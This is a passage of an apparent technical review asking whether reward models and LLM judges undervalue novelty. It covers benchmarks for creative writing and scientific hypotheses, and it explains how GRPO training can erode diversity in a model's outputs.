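First, they asked it for a story that it would give a probability below 10%. The results were no less predictable than ordinary stories. The researchers suspect that the model turned to melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which another language model would easily predict. Zhang and colleagues had found that similar requests made a larger model's answers more varied, but a set of stories can be varied even if each one is predictable.

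Second, they raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3. This increased surprise by 0.77 nats per token but made the stories less coherent. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks how it can be missing from the map. The two researchers rated four pairs for coherence without knowing which temperature produced each story. The ordinary stories all got 5 out of 5, while the high-temperature ones got 2, 3, 4 and 4.

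Third, they generated ordinary stories and paired those that happened to differ in predictability. The gap in predictability was much smaller, at 0.18 nats. In the four pairs with the widest gaps, the less predictable stories scored 4.5, 4, 2 and 1. One of the low-scoring stories describes a clock as a neon display and then as a metal ball. Both raters considered the story that scored 4.5 better and more creative than its more predictable partner, so surprising stories could be good.

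The raters preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. A judge that did the same might have a typicality bias, or might be penalising the other stories for not making sense. The researchers had set a minimum quality for the less predictable stories beforehand, and these fell short, so they never gave the pairs to a judge. Eight pairs and two raters, both authors of the paper, can't establish how often the problem occurs.

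Current models write far better than Zephyr, so the experiment may now be feasible. Researchers could also use human stories that readers have rated for quality, but the choice of readers would matter a great deal. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), experts rated human stories 1.25 points higher than AI stories on a five-point scale, while non-experts rated the AI stories 1.19 points higher. Two stories that experts rate equally could therefore get very different ratings from other readers, and the same judge could appear biased or fair depending on whose ratings researchers used to match the stories.

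## Creative writing and open questions: reward models against human readers

Stories have no correct answer, so researchers can only check a reward model for fiction against readers' judgements. Several groups have collected these judgements for stories, poems and responses to open-ended requests, and compared reward models with them. Most of these comparisons measure how well a reward model recognises good writing. The data are rarely enough to determine whether it gives lower scores to unusual writing of the same quality.

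### Original texts against predictable ones

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, in 51 categories ranging from poetry to product manuals. After the researchers removed texts with serious errors of grammar or fact, trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant original and publishable, a 2 competent but predictable, and a 1 formulaic. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

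A typical English pair therefore contains one original text and one predictable one. The table shows how often each of seven reward models scored the annotators' choice higher. Random guessing would match the annotators 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
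| Skywork Gemma 27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7%. The 81.8% that the paper's abstract gives for generative reward models is the best model's result in English. The three generative models averaged about 65% across both languages, and the weakest did worse than the scalar RM-Mistral in each.

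The average for the scalar reward models also hides some real ability. On 1,200 pairs, guessing would almost always score between 47% and 53%, so RM-Mistral's 62.6% can't be luck. AceMath was built for mathematics and would be an unlikely choice for judging poems. Its English results are identical to Skywork Gemma's in seven of the eight genres, so one of the two rows presumably contains a copying error.

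Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the match is poor. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). Many reward models favour long answers, and that bias should have helped them here. This makes the scalar models' low scores look worse and the best generative model's score a little less impressive.

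The paper also emphasises swings in accuracy between genres. On Chinese poetry, one scalar model agreed with the annotators 18.2% of the time and another 81.8%. However, nearly all the scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it has only 11 pairs. The two models would then have got 2 and 9 right, and random guessing would give a result at least that far from even about 7% of the time. English fiction spans many more categories, and the scalar models' scores on it still ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%, so some of the instability is probably real.

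### What a score near 50% means

A reward model that scores 50% on this benchmark is useless for choosing between such texts, but it doesn't necessarily dislike originality. Suppose that it scores a text by

r = a · quality − b · novelty + random error

and that the preferred text in every pair is one unit better and one unit more novel than its rival. The average gap between the two scores is a − b. A model with a = 0 and b = 0 can't see quality at all, and it scores 50%. A model with a = 1 and b = 1 sees quality well and penalises novelty just as heavily, and it also scores 50%.

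In training, the blind model would choose at random between two equally good stories, while the other would favour the conventional one. To tell the two models apart, researchers need pairs of texts in which quality and novelty vary separately. In WritingPreferenceBench they vary together, because originality counts towards quality in the scoring guide. The benchmark contains no comparison of conventional and unconventional texts of equal merit.

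A score well below 50% would be more informative, because it means a model tends to prefer the text annotators liked less. Ying and colleagues also tested 14 LLM judges, which averaged 53.9%. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs, about four standard errors below chance, and on 48.1% of the English pairs, which is close to chance. The Chinese result could reflect a dislike of originality, but o3 may instead have favoured visible structure. The losing Chinese text typically scored 1, a mark the annotators gave to writing that follows a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph.

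### Training on readers' choices

General-purpose reward models have seen few judgements of fiction, so their poor results could come from a lack of relevant data. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LitBench* with stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where users vote for the ones they like. They paired stories written for the same prompt, one with clearly more votes than the other. The winner had to be the later post, so it hadn't had more time to collect votes. They also removed pairs until winners were as likely to be shorter than their rivals as longer. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent ones for testing.

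A scalar reward model trained on these pairs agreed with the voters 78% of the time. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and small open models reached 56% to 60%. Careful selection of the pairs mattered more than their number. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time levelled off at 65%.

Fein and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which matched the scalar ones at 78%. Accuracy fell to 72% when these models had to write out their reasoning before the verdict. Ying and colleagues, however, had concluded from their own results that judging writing may require explicit reasoning. The Reddit experiment is the better test because it compares models trained on the same pairs with and without reasoning. The RM-R1 models also differ from the scalar ones in their training data and base models, and one of them barely beats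 chance despite reasoning at length. But the Reddit models learned their reasoning from GPT-4.1, so better examples might have helped.

The forum's readers don't seem to vote against surprising stories. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, such as one about a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories were often dry or confusing. A reward model that predicts these votes has probably learned to give higher scores to some kinds of surprise. But the forum's readers may expect a twist at the end, and the researchers didn't measure how unusual each story was. Every pair has a clear winner, so the benchmark can't show how a reward model scores two equally popular stories.

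*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which a reward model has to pick the preferred story out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Over 1,133 sets of stories, GPT-4o did best of the existing models with 66.3%, while trained reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%. The labelling method may have given GPT-4o some advantage, because four other language models ranked the stories first. People then checked those rankings, or ranked the stories themselves where the models disagreed strongly.

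The researchers sorted the sets by the quality that most distinguished the winner, and report that reward models generally did best on fluency. This fits the idea that reward models detect smooth prose more readily than originality. GPT-4o scored clearly higher on fluency (73.3%) than on creativity (63.7%). The difference was slight for the eight existing reward models, which averaged 30.6% on fluency and 28.5% on creativity, and three of them did worse on fluency than on creativity.

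After training on stories, two reward models no longer did worse on creativity than on fluency. Xia and colleagues trained a reward model based on Qwen3 8B on about 100,000 pairs of stories. It scored 78.8% on the creativity sets and 74.2% on the fluency sets, compared with 53.1% and 60.4% for the same base model used as an untrained judge. A Llama-based reward model also did better on creativity than on fluency after this training.

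Some of that gain may come from learning to spot machine-written prose. In about 30,000 of the training pairs, the researchers labelled a human-written story as better than a version that a language model had deliberately altered. They checked only 20 samples to see whether the human version was in fact better.

Three of the existing reward models scored clearly below 25%, so they picked the preferred story less often than random guessing would. Xia and colleagues also found that reward models tend to favour stories by language models over stories by people. Familiarity could explain this, since chatbot prose resembles the answers in most preference data, but so could differences in length, formatting or polish. The benchmark doesn't pair conventional stories with equally good unconventional ones, so the explanation remains open.

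### Answers that people rate about equally

Many requests to chatbots have no correct answer but aren't literary either, such as one for a two-sentence advertisement for a car-cleaning service. In *Artificial Hivemind*, better known for showing how alike different models' answers are, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually many ratings per answer for 50 requests of this kind. To keep the answers varied, they grouped those available for each request into 15 clusters and took one from each. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5. For ten pairs of answers per request, 25 people also said which answer was better or whether the two were similar. Six reward models then scored the answers.

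Jiang and colleagues compared people's preferences with the difference between the scores that one reward model, Tulu 3 8B, gave to the two answers in each pair. The correlation was 0.40 across all 500 pairs, but 0.21 across the 300 pairs that the most annotators had called similar in quality. They conclude that reward models are less well calibrated to people's judgements when answers are of similar quality.

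Even a reward model that worked equally well on every pair would show a fall like this. When people see little difference between two answers, there is less for its scores to match. Suppose the score gap is proportional to people's preference, plus an error whose typical size is the same for all pairs. If the selection multiplies the spread of people's preferences by u, the correlation changes from r to

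r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.40 and u = 0.5, this gives 0.21, so halving the spread would account for the whole fall. The paper doesn't report how much the spread narrowed, but it probably narrowed a lot, because the subset consists of the pairs on which people most often saw no difference.

The ratings of single answers show the same pattern. For these ratings, the average correlation for the six reward models was 0.33. The researchers tried several ways of picking the 40% of answers with the most similar ratings. The correlation stayed between 0.28 and 0.33 when they picked separately for each request, but dropped to between 0.10 and 0.16 when they picked from all the requests pooled together. Picking within each request preserves the differences between requests, so the ratings as a whole still vary a good deal.

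This also suggests that part of the original 0.33 arose because some requests received both higher ratings and higher scores than others. Such agreement helps little in training, which depends on comparing answers to the same request.

For the 30 answers on which people disagreed most, Jiang and colleagues found an average correlation that ranged from slightly below zero to 0.38, depending on how they measured disagreement. It is hard to draw any conclusion from that.

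The underlying worry is that reward models give very different scores to answers that people like equally, which would push a policy towards one of them for no good reason. Correlations can't test this because they don't show how large the score gaps are or which answer scores higher. A low correlation could result from a consistent preference for the more conventional of two equally liked answers, or from random errors.

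The researchers also measured how predictable each answer in the same data was to 56 language models. For every language model, people tended to prefer the more predictable answer in a pair, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.46. Predictability alone was thus a better guide to people's choices than five of the six reward models, which had correlations of 0.05 to 0.25.

As with the HelpSteer ratings, differences in quality could explain this. But the dataset has nearly everything needed to test whether reward models give higher scores to more predictable answers when the request and the average human rating are the same. If they do, reward models add a preference for typical text to whatever preference people already have. Jiang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

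### A plain and a strange version of the same story

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 ways. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these retellings in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. They then asked people and 13 language models which version better matched each style. The researchers point out that Queneau's versions are often less conventional than GPT-4's, so the pairs come fairly close to the comparison that the other datasets lack.

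In the most striking exercise, science fiction, Queneau's version has a Martian, a flying saucer and invented words such as "vrxtz", while GPT-4's turns the bus into a shuttle and the overcoat into a space jacket. Human readers who weren't told who wrote the texts split evenly, 15 to 15. The language models, also judging blind, chose GPT-4's version in 30 of 38 runs (78.9%).

The science-fiction result would fit a typicality bias if the readers' even split means that the two versions are equally good, but 30 readers are too few to show that, and the 38 runs are repeated attempts by the same 13 models. The question was also about matching a style, and a conventional piece of science fiction may do that better without being better writing. Across all 30 exercises, the language models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time when blind, and people chose it 55.3% of the time, so the models were,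 if anything, slightly less drawn to the more conventional texts than people were.

Telling the judges who wrote each text had a much larger effect. The language models chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped. People chose it 47.8% and 61.5% of the time, respectively. The models' stated reasons also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words when told that a person had written them and called them excessive when told that they came from an AI.

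Arguments about novelty were more stable than most. In a second study, Haverals and Martin compared the reasons the same judge gave for the same pair under correct and swapped labels. When the judge cited novelty both times, the argument switched to favour the other text in 13% of cases, compared with 30% for arguments about following the rules of an exercise, such as avoiding the letter e. A reward model in training normally receives no author's name, so the blind results are more relevant to a novelty penalty, and they show little sign of one in these judges.

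### Expert readers and everyone else

Each of these tests compares reward models with a particular group of readers, so a model that agrees with one group can look biased when compared with another. Ying and colleagues trained their annotators to reward originality, while Fein and colleagues relied on Reddit users and Jiang and colleagues on crowdworkers.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) shows how much trained writers and ordinary readers can differ in their judgments of prose. In the study, 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, wrote short passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same, using the same instructions and sample passages. The writers and 131 ordinary readers then judged pairs of passages without being told which were AI-generated, and no writer judged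 their own work.

The expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while the ordinary readers preferred the AI's. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The experts preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to the human passages 62% of the time, and the ordinary readers still preferred the AI's.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Ordinary readers talked about flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. Experts discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. The ordinary readers' reasons fit the research on processing fluency. Experts could therefore prefer an unusual passage that ordinary readers reject because it takes some effort to read.

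Combining the two groups' labels can make a reward model look blind. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary readers choose a certain human passage over an AI one 40% of the time and supply three-quarters of the labels. Experts choose it 83% of the time and supply the rest. The human passage then wins

0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.83 ≈ 0.51

of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of only 0.03. The reward model would be almost indifferent between two passages on which both groups have a definite view. Some of the near-chance results on creative writing could arise in this way, from readers whose tastes cancel out in the preference data.

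The passages in this study can't show which group judges novelty more favourably, because the task was to imitate an existing author. The experts judged the AI's writing more favourably once it imitated more closely.

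## Research hypotheses: what scientists and reward models favour

An experiment can eventually show whether a research hypothesis is true, a test of quality that stories lack. But the experiment may take years, and training a language model to propose hypotheses requires a reward much sooner. Researchers have built such rewards from scientists' ratings, peer reviews and citation counts, each of which can undervalue novel ideas in a different way.

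### Which AI hypotheses scientists would pursue

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle and background, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from that material, and the researchers sent each paper's authors five clearly different ones. The authors rated the novelty, feasibility and probability of each hypothesis on nine-point scales, and said how willing they would be to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

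To explain willingness, the researchers compared each scientist's ratings with that scientist's own averages, so that harsh and generous raters would not distort the result. An extra point of probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness, an extra point of feasibility with 0.13, and an extra point of novelty with 0.12.

Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists favoured probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones. That is easy to misread as a dislike of novelty, but the coefficient for novelty is positive. Of two hypotheses that a scientist considers equally probable and feasible, and that resemble the scientist's own work equally, the more novel one is slightly more attractive. Novelty just counts for much less than safety. If one hypothesis is two points more novel than another but one point less probable, the predicted difference in willingness is

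2 × 0.12 − 0.31 = −0.07

so the scientist would lean slightly towards the safer one. It takes about 2.6 points of novelty to make up for one point of probability. A reward model fitted to these labels would underweight novelty, but it would not penalise it at equal rated probability.

The probabilities are scientists' ratings, because nobody knows the true values. If scientists underestimate the chance that unfamiliar ideas are right, their ratings already contain a novelty penalty. Only experimental results could reveal that penalty, because the positive coefficient is estimated from the ratings themselves.

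Resemblance to the scientist's own work had a clearer effect. The researchers measured it by the cosine similarity between vectors representing the AI hypothesis and the authors' hypotheses. A rise of 0.1 in similarity went with 0.128 more points of willingness at equal ratings. Similar hypotheses also received higher ratings for probability (by 0.34 points) and feasibility (0.23), and lower ones for novelty (0.32). Combining these estimates gives a rough total:

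0.128 + 0.34 × 0.31 + 0.23 × 0.13 − 0.32 × 0.12 ≈ 0.23

Distance from the scientist's own idea therefore reduces willingness overall, even though novelty itself has a positive weight. A reward model trained on these choices would tend to favour hypotheses close to what the raters already do.

Scientists may prefer familiar hypotheses for reasons other than quality, such as already having the right equipment. The scientists in the study had also already investigated their own hypotheses, so they may have known that a close match was true. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that willingness may reflect personal resources, and that scientists might answer differently if asked to act as reviewers.

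### Novelty in human peer review

An earlier experiment did use scientists as reviewers. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran part of a grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals about endocrine-related disease and randomly assigned 15 to each researcher, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators rated a proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was judging it.

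To measure novelty, a librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers then ranked the proposals by the share of each one's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life-science papers. The predicted score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, a difference of about one standard deviation. The effect came mainly from the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

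Random assignment allowed a causal estimate of the effect of distance between a proposal and an evaluator's expertise, but not of the effect of novelty, because nobody can randomly make a proposal more novel and leave the rest of it unchanged. Evaluators gave proposals close to their own field about one point less than distant ones, perhaps because experts spot more flaws. This is the reverse of the survey's finding about resemblance, and it suggests that scientists who would happily pursue familiar ideas don't necessarily overrate them in other people's proposals.

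To estimate the effect of novelty, Boudreau and colleagues relied on statistical controls, including the topic, the author's publication record and the proposal's length. They had these for only 689 of the scores, or roughly 49 proposals at about 14 evaluators each. Perhaps ten of those proposals were in the most novel fifth. The researchers argue that hidden differences between proposals can matter little, because the controls explain the scores almost as well as a separate indicator for every proposal does. But a long list of controls can closely fit the average scores of 49 proposals without capturing which proposals were better.

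Scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for the rest, which counts against the explanation that evaluators simply found them harder to judge and made more random errors. Either the evaluators shared a bias or the novel proposals were less promising, which the paper does not rule out. A reward model trained on the scores would learn to score novel proposals lower in either case, just as one trained on helpfulness ratings would learn any typicality bias among annotators.

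The survey and the grant experiment are compatible. Boudreau and colleagues did not hold evaluators' beliefs about probability fixed, and the survey's coefficients imply that novelty has a negative net effect if each extra point of novelty lowers probability by more than 0.4 points. The grant experiment also measured novelty by keywords, whereas the survey used the scientists' impressions.

Other evidence on grants is mixed. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, cite a study by Ayoubi and others of a Swiss funding programme, in which scientists with a record of novel work received lower ratings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite a study by Machado of 139 Austrian proposals, in which human reviewers were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as novel, while GPT-4o was not. Reviewers who like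 a proposal may be inclined to call it novel, which would explain part of that result. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that all such comparisons treat the average reviewer's score as the right answer, although nobody knows how well reviewers pick the best proposals.

### Reward models on the same hypotheses

Bao and colleagues also tested whether existing reward models could tell which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. They set aside 5,000 pairs, each rated by a single scientist, and scored them with three of the best models on a public reward-model leaderboard. The table shows how often the models gave the higher reward to the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher.

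| Reward model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM Gemma 27B | 47% | 51% | 51% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 51% | 50% | 53% |

The results in the novelty column are fairly reassuring evidence against a strong novelty penalty, though the paper presents them as a failure to recognise novelty. The models were trained to reward good answers in general, not to identify the newer hypothesis. A model that strongly penalised novelty would have given the more novel hypothesis the higher reward far less than half the time. The Gemma-based model did so 47% of the time, which is a slight lean against novelty, and the other two showed no measurable lean in either direction.

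The creative-writing benchmarks mixed originality with quality. Here the scientists rated novelty separately from the other qualities, and the three reward models' scores barely reflect novelty or any of the others.

When Bao and colleagues asked LLM judges to rate each hypothesis separately, the judges gave nearly all of them scores in the upper middle of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings matched the scientists' novelty comparisons only 30% of the time, mostly because of ties. Its accuracy was 53% when it compared the two hypotheses directly. The most accurate judge in direct comparisons, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini with web search, reached 61%. Rewording the question in a logically equivalent way could still change the judges' choices.

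Judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (7.30 versus 6.20 for DeepSeek R1, and 6.67 versus 4.36 for Gemini). The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so there are no human scores for comparison, and the gap alone can't show that the judges were wrong. If they were, a reward based on their novelty scores would favour ideas that sound like a language model's.

Automatic measures did no better. Perplexity, averaged over four base models, was among those that performed near chance. Predictability is therefore a poor proxy for novelty here, as it is for maths solutions.

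### Training a reward model on the scientists' judgements

The researchers then trained their own reward model, based on Qwen3 14B, with a Bradley-Terry loss that also accounts for the gap between the two ratings in each pair. Both ratings in a pair came from the same scientist, which removes differences in overall generosity between scientists, including the tendency of highly cited scientists to be less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis.

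A general version of the reward model picked the more novel hypothesis 62% to 63% of the time, depending on the field, and a version trained only on biologists' ratings reached 69% in biology. The paper reports that conference reviewers agree on 61% of pairs, though this is only a loose benchmark because they were judging whole papers. The model's accuracy still shows that a reward model can learn part of what scientists mean by novelty.

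Novelty also conflicted somewhat with feasibility. A version trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis between 41% and 49% of the time, so a policy that maximised its score would tend towards impractical ideas. The general model scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately, which means a developer could choose how much each should count rather than adopt the weights implied by the scientists' willingness.

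Language models usually miss hypotheses that an expected effect will be absent, and reward models probably have little to do with this. Human authors proposed such hypotheses in 0.8% of the papers, and in 90.6% of those cases none of the 26 language models did. Base models did not propose them consistently more often than models with further training, which suggests that preference training isn't the main cause. Bao and colleagues point instead to the scarcity of published null results for models to learn from.

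### Citations as a reward

Collecting ratings takes scientists' time, but citation counts are available for millions of papers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) uses 720,341 training pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper has many more citations than the other. Its reward model, Scientific Judge, reads both papers' titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. GRPO training reinforces correct predictions.

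The 30-billion-parameter version was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A prediction counted only if the model gave it in both orders of presentation. Accuracy was about the same (83.1%) on papers from 2025, which postdate the training data. The judge also predicted which of two machine-learning papers had higher peer-review scores, with 88.5% accuracy.

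Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. Given a recent paper, the generator proposes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

reward = wins / (number of ideas − 1)

The average reward in each group is always one half, so training makes the model less likely to produce any idea that wins fewer than half its comparisons, however good the idea is.

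By majority vote, three language models chose the trained generator's ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time, though nobody carried out any of the ideas. Training the generator against a judge that had not learned from citations gave 73.0%, so learning from citations accounts for a modest part of the improvement.

### Work whose value is recognised late

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years, but their labels can only include citations received so far. Suppose one paper receives 20 citations a year for five years and then none. Another receives 2 a year for five years and then 30 a year. After two years, the first paper leads by 40 to 4. They draw level at 100 after eight years, and after fifteen the second leads by 310 to 100. A judge trained on a label from the second year would learn to prefer the first paper, even though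 the second has the greater impact by the paper's definition.

Late recognition appears to be more common among novel papers than conventional ones. Ke and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Wang and others in which novel papers were less likely to be highly cited in the first few years but more likely to be in the long run. Labels based on early citations would therefore systematically undervalue novel work relative to conventional work, even if every citation were deserved.

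A citation-based reward could still identify some work that is recognised late. The training data include older papers whose late citations have already accumulated, and the judge might learn what those papers have in common. But it would have to identify such work from a title and an abstract, and the next neglected idea may not resemble the previous ones. Tong and colleagues list delayed impact among their limitations and suggest modelling how citations change over time. Training only on papers at least ten years old would be simpler, but the judge would then learn the preferences of an earlier decade.

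This is hard to test. One could pair old papers that became famous late with papers that were popular at once and see which the judge prefers, but the underlying language model has probably read about the famous ones, so it could choose correctly from memory. The check on papers from 2025 avoids that problem but measures only early citations, so a judge that correctly favoured a slow starter would score lower.

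### Combining reviews, citations and synthetic comparisons

Peer reviews are available much sooner than citations, and a paper can do well on one and badly on the other. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu et al., 2026) therefore trains a reward model on both, together with synthetic pairs. For some of these pairs, a language model made an idea worse in one respect, such as novelty or feasibility. The 19,670 training pairs use a standard summary of each idea, with a title, question, motivations, methods and experimental plan. The reward model is an ordinary scalar model trained with a Bradley-Terry loss. It combines all these criteria into a single number, so users can't adjust the weight on novelty afterwards.

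The researchers tested it against 23 other evaluators. In the table, 50% is chance level. The last column covers 50 pairs in which two experts compared an idea from a human-written paper with one from a language model.

| Evaluator | Peer reviews | Citations | Human against AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 50.4% | 47.3% | 21% |
| InternLM2 20B Reward | 51.5% | 50.6% | 24% |
| Scientific Judge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 20% |
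| GPT-5.5 as judge | 58.0% | 58.8% | 79% |
| IdeaReward (Qwen) | 67.8% | 72.4% | 98% |

Scientific Judge did much worse here than in its own paper, especially on peer reviews. The summaries have no results section, whereas an abstract usually includes results. Its earlier success may therefore have depended partly on how impressive the findings sounded, which can't help in judging an untested idea. The two papers also selected their pairs differently.

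The most worrying results for general reward models are in the last column, where all eight that Xin and colleagues tested scored between 8% and 41%. They usually preferred the idea that the experts had rejected. Prose style probably does not fully explain this, since a language model presumably wrote the summaries of the human ideas too. Familiar content could explain the preference, as with the language-model stories that reward models favoured, but so could apparent novelty or extra detail, and the researchers did not match the ideas for either. IdeaReward's 98% also warrants some caution, because its training data included comparisons of human and AI ideas.

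The citation labels in this benchmark come from papers released since January 2025, so late recognition is an even bigger problem than in Tong and colleagues' data. Adding peer reviews doesn't solve it, because reviewers also judge a paper when it is new, and they may share the reluctance that Boudreau and colleagues found.

Xin and colleagues found the opposite error when they gave four LLM-based evaluators 50 ideas from papers that were already public. The evaluators called between 42% and 100% of them novel. One system found the original paper for 80% of the ideas and still gave every idea a high novelty score. Training on such scores would reward a policy for rediscovering published work.

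Combining everyone's judgements also hides disagreement about what makes a good idea. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model on each of five sets of ratings of the same 2,000 ideas, two from PhD researchers and three from language models. Each researcher's reward model correctly predicted the other researcher's preferences about 75% of the time. The reward models trained on language models' ratings correctly predicted the researchers' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time, so synthetic ratings are a risky substitute for a scientist's own.

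### Originality against predicted impact

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues rewarded originality directly in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (September 2026). "Night science" is the loose, intuitive side of research. Their agent receives the title of a US National Science Foundation grant and develops a proposal in up to five steps. It can search the literature, stage a debate between experts, or invert an assumption, and it chooses how adventurous each step should be.

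The basic reward covers only the finished proposal and averages its scores for distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance. A second version gives half the weight to the intermediate steps, rewarding each one for opening a new direction and for contributing to the final proposal.

The researchers compared each proposal with a reference that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the real project's abstract, outcomes and papers. GPT-5.1 judged which of the two was more original, and Scientific Judge predicted which would have more citations. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the agent, which is based on Qwen3 8B.

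| Training | Originality | Predicted citation impact |
|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 2.53% | 0.46% |
| Reward for the proposal | 56.32% | 29.89% |
| Reward for proposal and process | 61.61% | 26.20% |

Rewarding the process raised originality by 5.29 points and lowered predicted impact by 3.69. Neither difference is firmly established, because with fewer than 500 test topics, each has a standard error of roughly three points if the comparisons are treated as independent. Training on the finished proposal greatly improved both originality and impact, so the two do not always conflict.

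If the trade-off is real, one possible cause is that the process reward produced proposals that were both stranger and worse. One proposal, for a grant about online video lectures, suggested inserting deliberate errors for students to find. The idea was inventive, but the proposal backed it with numerical claims that nobody could verify, which justifies a lower score.

Scientific Judge may instead have undervalued the more original proposals because it was trained on papers' early citations. The paper has no measure of impact independent of that judge, apart from a check in which the judge's verdicts agreed with human annotators' 76.7% of the time. Experts would have to assess the proposals whose predicted impact fell to find out whether the drop was justified.

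The process reward also made the agent's proposals less diverse as a set. Kargupta and colleagues sorted them into seven kinds of research idea and measured how evenly the agent used all seven, with 1 as the maximum. Evenness fell from 0.94 to 0.85, even though the typical proposal became more original.

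## Diversity during training: what is lost, and at which stage

A loss of variety like the grant-proposal agent's can happen even if every score is fair, because a reward usually scores each answer without regard to how much it resembles the model's other answers. To work out how much of the loss comes from the reward model, it helps to see how scores turn into updates, and then to compare models before and after each stage of training.

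### A group of eight answers

The maths critics and Scientific Judge both learned through GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and a reward model score each one. The algorithm then converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

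Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Lambert notes that the scores can also come from a checker.

Suppose the policy produces the induction proof 75% of the time and the dot picture 25% of the time, so a typical group of eight has six induction proofs and two pictures. The two are equally good, but the reward model always scores induction 1.0 and the picture 0.9. The table shows what happens to the policy over two updates.

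| | Induction proofs | Dot pictures | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage of induction | Advantage of picture | Picture's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 2 | 0.975 | 0.043 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 12.3% |
| Second group | 7 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.033 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 6.7% |

The last column uses a simplified update that multiplies the probability of each kind of proof by e^(A/8), where A is that kind's total advantage in the group, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Real updates are far smaller, so the same decline would take many more steps.

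As the picture becomes rarer, more of the groups contain none. At a share of 25%, 10% of groups contain no picture, rising to 57% at a share of 6.7% and 92% at a share of 1%. If the developers then corrected the reward model so that the picture scored 1.1, the policy would seldom produce a picture for the algorithm to reward.

According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026), an answer is at risk of being lost when its probability is well below 1/K, where K is the number of answers in a group. An answer that rare almost never appears in a group, but it still loses probability whenever training raises the probability of the answers that do appear.

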